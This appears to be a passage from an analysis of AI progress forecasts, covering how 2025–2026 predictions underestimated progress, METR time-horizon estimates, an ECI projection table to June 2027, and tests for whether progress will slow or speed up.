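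In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

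This record is a reason to give more weight to the possibility of fast progress, but it comes from one short period. Many of the forecasts concerned the same few trends, so their errors are not independent. A forecaster who responds by doubling every estimate could be just as wrong if the trend changes.

Cotra's experience shows how hard it is to tell whether a forecast was too conservative. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from five hours for a model released ten weeks earlier, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. But METR's November estimate of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction. METR had switched to harder tasks by November, so its two estimates are not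 strictly comparable, and the forecast might have looked far too low on the old tasks.

### Slower or faster from here

The ECI gives a simple way to tell within about a year whether progress is slowing or speeding up. The table starts from Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June 2026.

| Points per year | Where the rate comes from | Best score in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Models without reasoning | 168 |
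| 14 | Reasoning models | 176 |
| 29 | Recent Anthropic models | 191 |

The last rate is the trend in METR's assessment of Anthropic, as dprkay describes it. It is only roughly comparable with the others because it uses Anthropic's version of the index and includes unreleased models. The intervals around recent scores are about three points either way, narrow enough to distinguish the three rates after a year.

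Progress could slow because compute grows more slowly. Developers may run out of chips to take from other users, or investors may stop covering developers' losses. The first table suggests the effect would be gradual. With methods improving 3× a year, slowing the growth of compute from 5× to 2.5× a year would reduce progress from about ten ECI points a year to eight. To confirm this explanation, we would need to see progress in ECI scores slow more at developers whose compute had stopped growing quickly than at those whose compute had not.

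Another argument is that reinforcement learning brought a one-time gain. The online comment *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued in 2025 that developers had rapidly increased the compute for reinforcement learning until it nearly matched the compute for pretraining. Once it caught up, time horizons would return to their older, slower trend, having gained less than a year on it. nostalgebraist's explanation of the speed-up at Anthropic implies the same. Horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, so the slowdown has not come as soon as the comment suggested it might. If the argument is right, progress should slow after reinforcement learning's share of compute stops rising, even if total compute keeps growing.

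AI's test scores could also keep rising while its usefulness grows more slowly. Naam's comparison and METR's results on judgement are some evidence for this. A company could check by saving a sample of its employees' real requests, giving the same sample to each new model, and having people grade the work without knowing which model produced it. If those grades barely rose while mathematics and programming scores kept climbing, the trends in this section would overstate AI's progress at ordinary work.

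Progress might instead speed up if base models and reinforcement learning improved together. METR hypothesises that so far one has improved while the other hardly changed. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with help from AI. The loss cannot keep falling by 0.156 a year for long, because part of it is unavoidable. But if OpenAI's loss kept falling that quickly through 2027 and the ECI also rose by well over 14 points, progress in 2026 would be hard to explain as merely delayed work.

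AI may also be speeding up research, as METR concluded about Anthropic. If so, gains from methods should come faster at every developer whose researchers rely heavily on agents. These gains should extend to pretraining and should not require an equally fast increase in compute for experiments. If only Anthropic's scores kept rising faster, the cause would more likely be something particular to Anthropic, such as new hires or a later start with reinforcement learning.
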